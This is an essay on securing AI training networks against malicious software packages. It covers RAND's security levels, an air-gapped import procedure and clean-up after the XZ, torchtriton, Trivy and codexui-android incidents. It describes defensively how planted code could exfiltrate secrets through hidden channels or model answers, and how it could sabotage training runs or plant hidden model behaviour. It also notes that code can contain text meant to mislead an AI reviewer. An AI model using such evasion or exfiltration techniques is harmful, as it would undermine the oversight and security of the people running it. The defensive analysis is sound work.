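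A defender who worries mainly about a careful intruder should put short-lived credentials, separate jobs and restricted connections ahead of rehearsing credential rotation. Those measures work even if nobody notices the intrusion, whereas rehearsal helps after an alarm, which a careful intruder tries not to cause. The company should also replace its remaining long-lived keys on a fixed schedule, even if it has no reason to think anyone has copied them.

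## Admitting outside software to an isolated training network

The strictest way to restrict connections is to air-gap the training network, so that it has no link to outside networks. On such a network, the false torchtriton package could not have sent out its DNS queries, and nobody could have sent a command to the XZ backdoor. But the network still needs PyTorch, GPU drivers and a Linux distribution, all of which need updates. Staff therefore have to bring in outside code, which can contain an intruder's code.

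### What RAND asks for at each level

The American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent the theft of model weights. It defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop more capable attackers than the one before. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | What it adds for outside software |
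|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Check a program's reputation before using it |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | Review the security of vendors and suppliers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Keep a software inventory; hold the supply chain to the company's own standard of security |
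| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state groups | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Run only programs on a strict list; require SLSA Level 3 for all software |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | Use only software developed internally or by an extremely reliable source |

SL3 is already hard to meet, because a volunteer like Lasse Collin of XZ Utils cannot match the security of a company with its own security team. PyTorch's wheels lack the signed build statements that SLSA Level 3 requires, so a company at SL4 would probably have to build PyTorch itself.

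Which outside software SL5 allows depends largely on who counts as "extremely reliable". A strict reading would exclude Linux and PyTorch, since many outsiders have contributed to both, while a loose one would have admitted XZ Utils in 2023, when nearly every Linux distribution relied on it.

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists 38 ways to attack a company that holds model weights and estimates how likely each class of attacker is to succeed at each one. Three of the attacks, all with the same estimates, involve outside products: code that the company builds into its own, services and equipment it uses, and machine-learning software, hardware or data that has been tampered with. RAND's examples of such tampering include torchtriton.

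| Method | Amateurs | Opportunists | Gangs and insiders | Standard state operations | Top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside code, services and equipment, or machine-learning supply chain | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Vendors with access to information | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Digital access to an air-gapped network | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 20–40% | 60–80% |

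These are rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed widely about supply chain attacks. Success means only that the attacker gets closer to the weights. The first two rows are for an ordinary technology company at SL1, while the last is for a case where the air gap exists, so comparing them does not measure the effect of isolation. But the experts evidently thought that an air gap would stop most standard state operations but not most top-priority ones.

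### Secrets that fit on a page

RAND's five levels from 2024 cover only the theft of weights. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend them to the techniques and know-how that improve models. Supply chain checks begin at the third of their five levels, and the top two divide the supply chain into compartments. The researchers advise companies that may need those levels to start planning supply chain verification now, because it can take years.

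Limiting how fast data can leave a network protects model weights from a malicious package much better than it protects ideas, because weights take up far more data. At SL4, RAND calls for hardware that enforces such a limit where the weights are stored. If the limit were one megabit per second, a terabyte of weights would take about 93 days to get out, which gives the company time to notice. A ten-kilobyte description of a new training method would take less than a tenth of a second. Even a hidden channel carrying ten bits per second could send it in just over two hours. A company that wants to protect its ideas therefore has to put more effort into keeping malicious code out.

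### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of detailed requirements for RAND's top level. It puts all sensitive research on an isolated network and, within that network, puts the machines that can read the weights in "Weight Enclaves". Training takes place in these enclaves, where only tested and signed code may run and nobody may write code interactively. Elsewhere on the isolated network, people and AI models can run unreviewed code in confined environments with few privileges.

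All outside data, including code, has to wait in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening. The screening mainly checks for material designed to attack AI models, such as poisoned training data. People then review what the screening flags, or a sample of it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

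Most of the draft's supply chain requirements concern hardware, such as inspecting components for tampering. The most useful one for software is that a company should rewrite critical components itself if it cannot accept the risk of using someone else's, and keep the source code, build scripts and tests needed to maintain them. Others rely on contracts, for example to make suppliers pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. This does not work for much open-source software, because unpaid maintainers have no contract with the companies that use their code. Guidance from America's National Security Agency and its partners has a similar limitation. It lists software as one of six parts of the AI supply chain, but TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* describes the guidance as a basis for questions and requirements to put to vendors.

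The draft covers only measures that companies must plan years ahead. A secure building takes years to construct, and chip makers must design security features into a processor before manufacturing it. The task force behind the draft wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. It chose those years with automated AI research in mind, since a model that can do such research would be an especially valuable target.

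Companies appear to be far from this. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force's page at the Institute for Security and Technology, states that current best practice at leading AI developers does not reach SL5 and probably will not before AI research is automated. According to Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable risks. Those plans may have changed since. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, but the draft states that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement.

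### An import procedure

Thiergart and colleagues leave the details of importing software to each company. A workable procedure could have eight steps, and the torchtriton and XZ attacks show what each step would catch.

1. An engineer requests an exact version and explains why the network needs it. The request lists every transitive dependency and the index it should come from. For a PyTorch nightly build, the list would have assigned torchtriton to PyTorch's own index, so a copy from PyPI would have broken the rule. XZ 5.6.0 would have arrived among many routine updates to a Linux distribution, and probably nobody would have questioned it.
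2. A reviewer reads the changes since the last approved version and compares the release with its public repository. This was the best chance to notice XZ's altered build script. In torchtriton, the reviewer would have found a program that the genuine package did not contain.
3. The company rebuilds the package from the repository on a clean machine without internet access. This would have removed both threats, because neither XZ's script nor torchtriton's extra program was in the projects' public source code. Some software doesn't allow this step at all. NVIDIA, for example, does not publish the source code of its main cuDNN library.
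4. Scanners and a language model examine the package and its differences from the previous version. They would have had a fair chance of flagging torchtriton, which read login keys, and a smaller chance with XZ. Thiergart and colleagues warn that code can contain text written to mislead an AI reviewer.
5. The package runs in a sealed copy of the training environment that contains fake credentials and a server that records DNS queries. Torchtriton would have tried to send out the fake keys as soon as something imported it. It used techniques to avoid analysis in virtual machines, so the trial should use a physical one. XZ would have slowed each login by half a second, which the company would have noticed only if the trial included SSH logins and somebody timed them.
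6. Two people other than the requester approve the import, each with a separate hardware key. They depend on the earlier results, so this step alone would have stopped neither package. It guards against a bribed employee or a stolen account. The hardware keys matter because an intruder may steal the approvers' tokens, as at LiteLLM.
7. The package goes into an internal mirror, which is the only index that machines on the isolated network use. The mirror holds one approved file for each package, version and type of machine, so a stranger's package cannot take the place of the real torchtriton. The company also records which scanner versions it used, so that it can scan old packages again when scanners improve.
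8. The files cross into the network through a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in one direction only. A machine inside checks both approvals before accepting them. An SSH connection needs traffic in both directions, so an attacker could not have used the diode to reach the XZ backdoor.

USB sticks are a poor substitute for a data diode because they can carry data out as well as in. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks over 15 years that used USB devices to cross air gaps. Almost half of them ran automatically when someone plugged in the device.

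A company that cannot take all eight steps should start with the rebuild and the mirror. Together they would have kept out the XZ Utils and PyTorch attacks, and both can be largely automated. They would not stop malicious code in the public repository itself, so somebody still has to read the changes.

The procedure also delays news from outside, including security warnings. If a company had admitted XZ 5.6.0, Freund's warning would not have reached the isolated network by itself. Someone outside the network has to follow security announcements, compare them with the mirror's contents and have the authority to withdraw a package the same day.

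### The review load

Nevo writes that leading AI companies can have billions of lines of code. That figure seems to come from Google's company-wide repository, most of which is unrelated to training models. A better starting point is the number of packages in a training environment and how often they change.

Suppose an isolated network uses 600 outside packages, each with a new version every two months on average. That makes 300 updates a month. Assume 285 are small and take two hours each, including both approvals. The other 15 are large, such as a new kernel, driver or version of PyTorch, and take 40 hours each. The total is 1,170 hours a month. If each reviewer has 130 hours a month for this work, the company needs nine reviewers.

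These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how carefully people read. If a small update took eight hours instead of two, the company would need 22 reviewers. Forty hours may also be too short for a large update. PyTorch 2.13 contained 3,328 recorded changes, so a reviewer covering all of them in 40 hours would have 43 seconds for each. At five minutes per change, the release would take 277 hours.

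Reviewers would have to choose what to read. They could concentrate on build scripts, code that runs at startup, new compiled files and anything that handles network connections or credentials, and leave the rest to automated tools. This would have been a good strategy against XZ's build script, but it would work less well against a small, deliberate error in a mathematical function.

Admitting the software for the first time takes longer than updating it. At eight hours for each of the 600 packages, the first review would take nine people about four months, even if they did nothing else. A company that wants to reach SL5 within six months should therefore start its import procedure well before it cuts the connection.

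Nine reviewers, or even 22, would be a small expense for a company that trains the largest models. The wait is a bigger problem. A researcher who wants to try a new library might wait a week for the release delay to pass and another week for review, then find after an hour that the library is no use.

### What planted code can do without a way out

An air gap hinders an attacker even after malicious code gets in. The attacker receives no reports and cannot send new instructions, so the code has to work the first time on machines the attacker may never have seen. This favours states, which have the resources to study the target first, and attacks that can do damage without further guidance.

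The best-known precedent is Stuxnet, malware that sabotaged equipment in Iran's nuclear programme. According to a press report that RAND cites, a mechanic allegedly helped bring it in on a USB device. A malicious package on a training network could similarly introduce small errors into some calculations, so that an expensive run produced a worse model. Engineers would probably look for an ordinary bug first. The package could also falsify test results or give the model a hidden behaviour that took effect after release. RAND's 2024 report leaves such sabotage out of its scope, so a company that meets one of its levels is not necessarily as well protected against sabotage as against the threats the report covers. The SL5 draft does include model integrity among its aims.

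One possible check is to repeat short stretches of a training run on a second set of machines with older, separately built software, and compare the results. Different software versions can produce slightly different numbers even when neither has been tampered with, so this would catch large errors more reliably than small ones. Computing time is expensive, but repeating 1% of a run would add only about 1% to the computing bill, which seems reasonable for a final training run.

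Planted code can also make another attack easier. Jia Tan's sabotage of the Landlock check in XZ only disabled a protection. On an isolated network, a malicious library could weaken the random numbers used for encryption keys or keep certain events out of the logs, and a dishonest employee could then exploit either change. A list of permitted programs does not prevent this, because the library is on the list. Thiergart and colleagues describe a similar problem on AI processors, where operations that are each permitted can leak data when combined. They suggest that the hardware should check the order of operations as well as each signature.

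Finally, the code can wait for an accidental connection to the internet, and one may be enough. Operators of many classified networks test automatically whether their systems can reach the internet. One expert told RAND that accidental communication occurred about 300 times a year on such networks, though RAND does not specify whether that figure is for each network or for all of them combined.

The code could also create an opportunity itself by disrupting an important service, which it is well placed to do from inside the network. RAND describes attackers using this tactic in the hope that staff will connect an outside device to repair the service. At SL5, RAND recommends putting security ahead of availability and forbidding such connections even when a critical system has failed. A company should agree on that rule in advance and keep repair equipment inside the network, because the pressure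 to make an exception will be greatest when an expensive training run has stopped.

A company eventually has to let customers use its models, and planted code could use this as a more regular way to send information out, hidden in the models' answers. The SL5 draft requires a physical limit on the data leaving each Weight Enclave and suggests removing unnecessary output, such as a model's intermediate reasoning, before it crosses the boundary. But the answers still have to leave, and an algorithmic insight takes up very little data.

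### Research speed and the case for a smaller stack

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the top two security levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The most controversial measures were those that would slow research, restrict collaboration or change a company's culture. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting a company's methods to conflict even more with productivity, because those methods are spread across people, documents and conversations.

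Supporters of SL5 mostly accept that it would be costly. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls protecting weights from the most capable attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security, but warns that a theft could erase years of technological advantage. Nevo argues that competition discourages companies from paying for this protection, because a company that slows down alone may lose to its rivals. He wants the American government to help develop the tools now, so that companies can adopt them quickly if they become necessary. He thinks having that option does not by itself slow AI progress.

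Doubts about SL5 are reasonable, because nobody has shown that it would stop a state willing to spend a billion dollars. They are a weaker argument against the intermediate steps. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones, so measures that stop only the standard operations would still prevent most attempts. AI companies also do not appear to have fully achieved SL3. The package attacks of 2026 came mostly from groups that SL3 should stop, yet those groups still reached laptops and a signing job at OpenAI.

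Using fewer packages is the least controversial measure, and it helps at every level. RAND wants code that accesses the weights to use as little outside code as possible, even at SL3. Nevo proposes research into replacing insecure dependencies with verified alternatives. AI models could write some of these, but a company that replaces a widely used library loses the outside users who find its bugs, as Freund found the XZ backdoor.

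Removing small packages saves less review time than it might seem. If the company in the example cut its stack from 600 packages to 150 but still had 15 large updates a month, it would need five or six reviewers instead of nine. The larger benefit is that it would no longer depend on hundreds of small projects, many of which may have a single tired maintainer.

A company can keep most of this benefit without imposing the small stack on everyone. Researchers can try new libraries on small models outside the isolated network, provided the experiments don't reveal valuable methods, and then request only the few libraries that prove useful. Experiments that would reveal such methods can run inside the network, in confined environments that offer a wider choice of approved packages. Only the machines that read the weights of the most capable models need the smallest stack, and their software changes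 less often because teams avoid replacing libraries during a training run.

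## Finding and removing access that outlasts the package

A team that avoids replacing libraries during a training run also keeps any malicious code those libraries already contain. When a registry deletes a malicious release, it only stops new downloads from that registry. Copies may remain in container images, caches and mirrors. The credentials the code stole still work, and any second program it installed keeps running. A maintainer who published the release on purpose can also publish another.

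### Copies in images and mirrors

In August 2025, more than a year after Freund exposed the XZ backdoor, 12 Debian images on Docker Hub still contained it. Binarly, a firmware security company, found them while testing its detection tools on nearly 15 terabytes of images (*Persistent Risk*, 2025). Ten of the 12 have names dated 11 March 2024, when Debian's testing and unstable versions both included the backdoor.

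Other people had built images on top of Debian's backdoored images. Docker Hub doesn't show which images are built on a given base image, so Binarly listed likely repositories by hand and checked each one. It found 24 more affected entries, including eight for the computer-vision library OpenCV and one for running self-hosted GitHub build machines. Four of the 24 were the newest version in their repository, so updating would not have removed the backdoor. The true number is probably much higher, because Docker Hub has nearly 12 million repositories and Binarly did not check images based on Fedora or images built on top of those derived from Debian's.

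Binarly asked Debian to remove the 12 images. Debian's cloud team replied on the mailing list that it did not maintain them and that Binarly should report the problem to another project. The images' maintainers then refused to remove them. According to The Hacker News (2025), they had left the images in place as "a historical curiosity" because they considered an attack through a container extremely unlikely. It's FOSS's *Security Researchers Find XZ Utils Backdoored Debian Images on Docker Hub* quotes one maintainer, Tianon Gravi, who added that nobody should have used these development images in production even when they were new.

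Gravi is right that the direct danger is small, since few containers run an SSH server. But some training jobs run one in each container so that the machines can start processes on each other. People were also still using such images, as Binarly's Alex Matrosov told The Hacker News that the company began investigating when it detected the malicious code in a customer's systems and traced it to images from Docker Hub. Researchers who want a sample could keep one where no build job will download it by accident.

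Malicious Python packages can remain in mirrors, which are copies of PyPI run by other organisations, after PyPI removes them. *IntelliRadar* (2024) reports that mirrors get no formal notice of these removals, and it found more than 1,000 such packages in them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) reports more than 4,500. A company's internal mirror has the same weakness. Delaying the adoption of new releases keeps most malicious packages out, but someone has to delete any that get in from the internal mirror as well.

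Many container tools use the Go programming language. Google's public Go proxy stores each version of a module, Go's term for a package, so that old builds continue to work. In *Beyond Takedown*, Bae and Yagemann (2026) traced a 2025 campaign that copied legitimate modules and added code to download and run other programs. They identified 2,289 malicious versions. Of those they had also found through GitHub, 74 had lost their repositories by June 2025, but the proxy still supplied all 74 in July. The proxy also supplied 1,577 of 1,586 versions whose repositories were missing when Bae and Yagemann checked GitHub in August. This is weaker evidence because they downloaded those versions in July, when some of the repositories may still have been online. After they reported the problem, Google dealt with 1,377 versions.

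Libraries copied into other packages are harder to find. A post on Python's discussion forum, *CPython, PyPI, and many Python packages are not affected by the backdoor*, reports that a search of PyPI packages found no copy of XZ 5.6.0 or 5.6.1. Few projects would have had time to copy either version in the five weeks before Freund's warning.

A list of pinned hashes, often called a lock file, can also include a malicious release if a team made the list while the release was available. Once the registry deletes the package, installation normally fails safely. But if an internal mirror still has the package, the malicious release installs and passes the hash check.

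### Stolen credentials: the Trivy breach

Replacing credentials after a theft can fail to lock the attacker out, even when the victim acts quickly. In late February 2026, attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's GitHub build jobs to steal a token with extensive rights. The Trivy team disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, concedes in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) that it missed some, and that the attackers kept access through credentials that still worked.

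OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) adds a possible explanation. The team did not revoke all the old credentials at once, and replacing them took several days. During that time, an intruder with one working token could have copied the new secrets as the team created them. The advisory does not establish that this happened, but both accounts attribute the next attack to the incomplete rotation.

At about 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's GitHub action to malicious code. The attacker also published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The code in the action collected credentials and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the results they expected. Aqua says it contained the attack within three hours, but on 22 March the attacker published two more malicious images and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public. Docker's *Trivy supply chain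 compromise* (2026) therefore warns anyone who downloaded the image tagged "latest" between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March.

The attacker had now returned after two clean-ups. On 24 March somebody published the malicious LiteLLM releases, apparently with credentials that the compromised scanner had exposed. PyPI also reported a second compromised package, telnyx, whose malicious version was available for 3 hours and 42 minutes. Within four weeks, one token stolen from Trivy had led to malicious releases of other developers' software.

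If the malicious Trivy release was not running in a GitHub job, as on a developer's own machine, it also saved a script called `sysmon.py` in the user's home folder and set it to run as a background service. The script waited five minutes, then began checking an outside server for more code to download and run. On 20 March the server returned a link to a joke music video, but by 22 March it was supplying a real payload. Deleting Trivy would not have removed the script, and neither would replacing a container if the home folder was on shared storage, as it often is on a cluster.

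### A month of silent theft: codexui-android

Most credential thefts in 2026 were discovered within hours, but one aimed at users of an AI coding tool lasted about a month. The npm package codexui-android lets people control OpenAI's Codex from a web page, and had about 27,000 downloads a week. In *Legitimate-Looking Codex Remote UI Secretly Steals Your AI Tokens*, Eriksen found that the package was harmless for its first month. After that, each version sent the user's Codex login file to an outside server whenever the program started. Hackread's *27,000-Download Codex UI Tool Secretly Stole OpenAI Refresh Tokens* (2026) dates the disclosure to 27 May.

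The theft was hard to notice because the tool worked as advertised. The receiving address began with "sentry", the name of an error-reporting service that the tool also used, so the traffic looked routine. The malicious code was never in the public GitHub repository, so a reviewer who compared the repository with the published package would have found it. A seven-day release delay would still have left users exposed for about three weeks.

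The login file included a refresh token, which a program uses to obtain new access tokens without the user logging in again. Eriksen says this one does not expire. A user who removed codexui-android would therefore still have had to revoke the token.

Aikido, the security company where Eriksen works, asked the package's developer for comment. The developer posted that they had lost access to their npm account, then replaced this with a statement that did not address the findings. Aikido did not save a copy of the first statement. Deliberate theft by the developer seems more likely than a hijacked account, because two of the developer's Android apps also installed the package and a comment in the code described sending the tokens "always".

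### The role Jia Tan would have kept

If Freund had taken the slow SSH logins for an ordinary bug and reported them to XZ, the report would have gone to an address that Jia Tan read. Jia Tan could then have published a faster version that still contained the backdoor. Something similar happened with the Valgrind errors. A team that upgraded from 5.6.0 to 5.6.1 would have replaced one backdoored release with another.

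Jia Tan would also still have been able to publish releases, receive alerts from OSS-Fuzz and run the website. Collin could take back the website after the attack because he still controlled the project's main domain, according to *Timeline of the xz open source attack*. A project's founder should keep at least one such control that a newer maintainer cannot change.

Jia Tan's pending role in the Linux kernel had gone beyond a proposal. Collin (2024), in *[PATCH 01/11] MAINTAINERS*, wrote "Nowadays Jia Tan is the other maintainer" in a change submitted on 20 March that also listed Jia Tan as its reviewer. On 29 March Corbet (2024), who edits the Linux news site LWN, noticed that the changes had already been in linux-next for a few days. Kernel developers use linux-next to test work for a coming version. The changes had not reached the main kernel, and the revised set for Linux 6.12 dropped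 Jia Tan, according to Phoronix's *Updated XZ Code For The Kernel Looks Like It's Ready For Linux*.

Even as a listed maintainer, Jia Tan would have needed Andrew Morton, a senior kernel developer, to pass on any changes to XZ's kernel code. But Morton looks after a great deal of code and would have had good reason to rely on the listed maintainers. Removing a malicious release of XZ Utils would not have affected that trust, so cleaning up after a dishonest maintainer has to cover every project where the person has a role.

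### An image built on 27 December 2022

Suppose a team builds a training image on 27 December 2022 with that day's PyTorch nightly build and uses it on a shared cluster until the end of April. The image contains the fake torchtriton package. From 30 December, PyPI no longer supplies the malicious file, so new builds are safe. But the cluster starts its containers from the stored image without contacting PyPI, so the team's jobs still run with the fake package installed.

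Each time one of those jobs imports triton, the malicious program runs again and reads the credentials it finds. If the team replaces its SSH keys in January but makes the new ones available in the same container, the program takes those too. The uploader may have stopped collecting data by then, but the program would still send its DNS queries, and somebody else might register the domain after it lapsed.

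PyTorch published a one-line command for checking whether a machine is affected. It locates the triton package without importing it, so the check does not start the malicious program, and then looks for the program's file in one folder. The command examines only the Python environment it runs in, so results can differ between environments on the same machine.

| Place | After PyPI deletes the package | What PyTorch's check reports |
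|---|---|---|
| New installation from PyPI | No malicious file | Not affected |
| The team's training image | Malicious program still runs | Affected |
| The cluster's login server | Stolen SSH keys still work | Not affected |
| Internal mirror or pip's cache | File may still be there | Nothing, because it does not look there |
| A laptop after uninstalling the package | Keys taken earlier still work | Not affected |

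The team therefore has to run the check inside every image, including old ones. With hundreds of images, it would be quicker to search them all for the program's hash, which PyTorch also published. That search can include the mirror and the caches.

PyTorch told users to uninstall torchtriton and three related packages, and to empty pip's cache. This works on a laptop, but uninstalling packages in a running container doesn't change the image, so the next container starts with them again. Rebuilding the image may not help either. Docker normally reuses a stored layer if the build instruction has not changed, so an instruction to install the newest nightly build could still produce December's layer in January. The team has to tell Docker to ignore its stored layers when rebuilding, then delete the old image so that nobody uses it again.

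### Cleaning up, in order

The clean-up begins with a search for every installation made while the malicious release was available. The team should use the widest published window, because estimates can differ, as they did for LiteLLM in March. LiteLLM shared scripts that search GitHub and GitLab job logs for the malicious versions. Such a search can fail if logs have expired, an inventory is incomplete or a version label is misleading. The Trivy attacker gave each malicious commit the author, date and description of the genuine one it replaced, so a job's log could show a familiar version tag. A careful search could still detect the forgeries, because they lacked GitHub's signature and commits dated 2021 or 2022 followed directly from one dated March 2026.

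Before anyone deletes an affected system, the team should disconnect it from the network and copy its disk, its memory if possible, and the relevant logs. People under pressure often wipe the machine first and lose the only record of what ran. Even complete records may not show what the attacker took. Victims of torchtriton could decrypt the recorded DNS queries, but the Trivy malware encrypted the stolen data with a public key, so only the attacker, who has the private key, can decrypt it. If its main server was unreachable, the malware could upload the data to a new repository called `tpcp-docs` in the victim's GitHub account. A victim who finds this repository should make it private and keep it as evidence.

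The team can then rebuild from sources it has reason to trust, on machines that never ran the package. It has to choose a version from before the intruder had access, which can be difficult. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM's staff checked their last 20 releases and had an outside firm review the result. The company also published hashes of the releases it had verified. After the XZ attack, Debian considered going back to a version even older than the one in its emergency fix. The rebuilt image can still be compromised if the build uses a cached layer, a contaminated mirror or an infected machine. Rebuilding also doesn't remove anything the package put outside the image, such as `sysmon.py`.

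The team should revoke every exposed credential as soon as it has disconnected the infected machines, because thieves may try them within hours, as they did after LiteLLM's October attack. It should start with credentials that can read or create others, and accept that some services will stop. It should issue replacements only after the rebuild, because new secrets are safe only on clean machines. Replacing credentials one at a time over several days keeps services running but risks repeating Trivy's mistake. Teams also often change passwords but forget to revoke login sessions, refresh tokens and any SSH keys an intruder has added to a server.

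The team then has to look for later use of what the attacker took, such as logins from new places, new accounts and keys, unexpected releases, and cloud requests at odd hours. It should check activity under familiar names too, because the Trivy attacker made some changes under the names of two real GitHub users. An attacker who uses a valid credential carefully may look like its owner in every record. The team should keep monitoring for months after the clean-up, since the Trivy attacker returned three days after Trivy's team thought it had contained the attack.

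Finally, someone has to record what the evidence cannot rule out and decide how to respond. On the day of Freund's warning, Corbet pointed out that the XZ backdoor would have run on many Linux distribution maintainers' machines. If an attacker had already used it, he wrote, the real problem could already be elsewhere. Debian could not rule this out. Besides reinstalling its build machines, its listed clean-up tasks included replacing some test machines and withdrawing cloud images and archived packages.

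For the team with the December image, the hardest question is whether somebody used a stolen SSH key to alter its checkpoints. If the team has hashes of the checkpoints on a system that the key gave no access to, it can compare them. Without those hashes or complete login records, it has to choose between retraining and accepting the risk. Accepting the risk is probably reasonable for a research model, but if the model will run in hospitals or write a company's code, the team should at least go back to the last checkpoint from before 27 December. The check for misuse usually fails because people record "no evidence of misuse" as though it meant that no misuse took place, even if the relevant logs no longer exist.

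### What known cases can reveal about lasting footholds

Estimates of how long malicious packages survive vary widely. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (2020) found that malicious packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. A few long cases raised that average well above the median of 67 days. The longest lasted 1,216 days, after an attacker took over an abandoned npm package. *CHASE* (2026) cites a longer case, a package that stole Amazon cloud credentials and stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, with 37,100 downloads.

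A malicious package can still do harm after it is discovered. In *An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (2023), 72% of the malicious packages were last downloaded long after they were discovered, though some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated mirrors.

The hijacked releases of 2026, such as LiteLLM's, mostly lasted hours. This does not prove that defenders have become that much faster, because the cases differ. Popular packages have many users and several security companies watching them, which obscure packages may lack. The credential thieves of 2026 also wanted quick results and took little care to hide.

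A more basic problem with all these figures is that nobody can measure how long an attack lasted until somebody finds it. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructs 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers published with stolen credentials. It includes an incident only if an advisory or a published investigation names the malicious versions and attributes them to stolen credentials. This rule is sensible for studying known attacks, but it excludes every attack that nobody noticed or that people mistook for a bug.

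Suppose attackers plant 100 backdoors on the same day. Sixty are crude, and defenders find them all within a week. The other 40 are well hidden, and each has a 10% chance of discovery in any year. After two years, defenders have found about eight of the hidden ones, so they know of 68 cases. Detection looks fast because defenders found nearly nine in ten of those within a week, even though about 32 of the original 100 backdoors are still in place.

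Researchers can reduce this bias by searching systematically instead of waiting for reports. Bae and Yagemann's scan of the Go index found 1,899 malicious versions that their own search of GitHub had missed, 83% of the total. Binarly's scan found images that had been public for 17 months. However, both scans looked for techniques already known from earlier attacks, so they could have missed a backdoor that used a new one.

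The studies also measure how long packages stay available, but not how long stolen credentials keep working or how long a dishonest maintainer keeps a role. The available evidence on those comes from single cases. The key used in LiteLLM's October attack still worked 136 days after the company had published it by accident, and Jia Tan held the right to publish XZ's releases for about a year before using it for the backdoor. Neither figure is an upper limit, because the attackers' own actions led to discovery in both cases, and they would probably have kept their access for longer if they had done nothing.

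A team can make access expire, which limits how long a copied malicious file or a stolen key stays useful even if nobody notices the intrusion. For example, it can delete training images after 90 days and rebuild them from current sources, and it can give every credential an end date. Old images that researchers need to reproduce results can stay in an archive and run only on machines without network access or credentials. These rules do not protect against a dishonest maintainer, because the scheduled rebuild would install that maintainer's next release.
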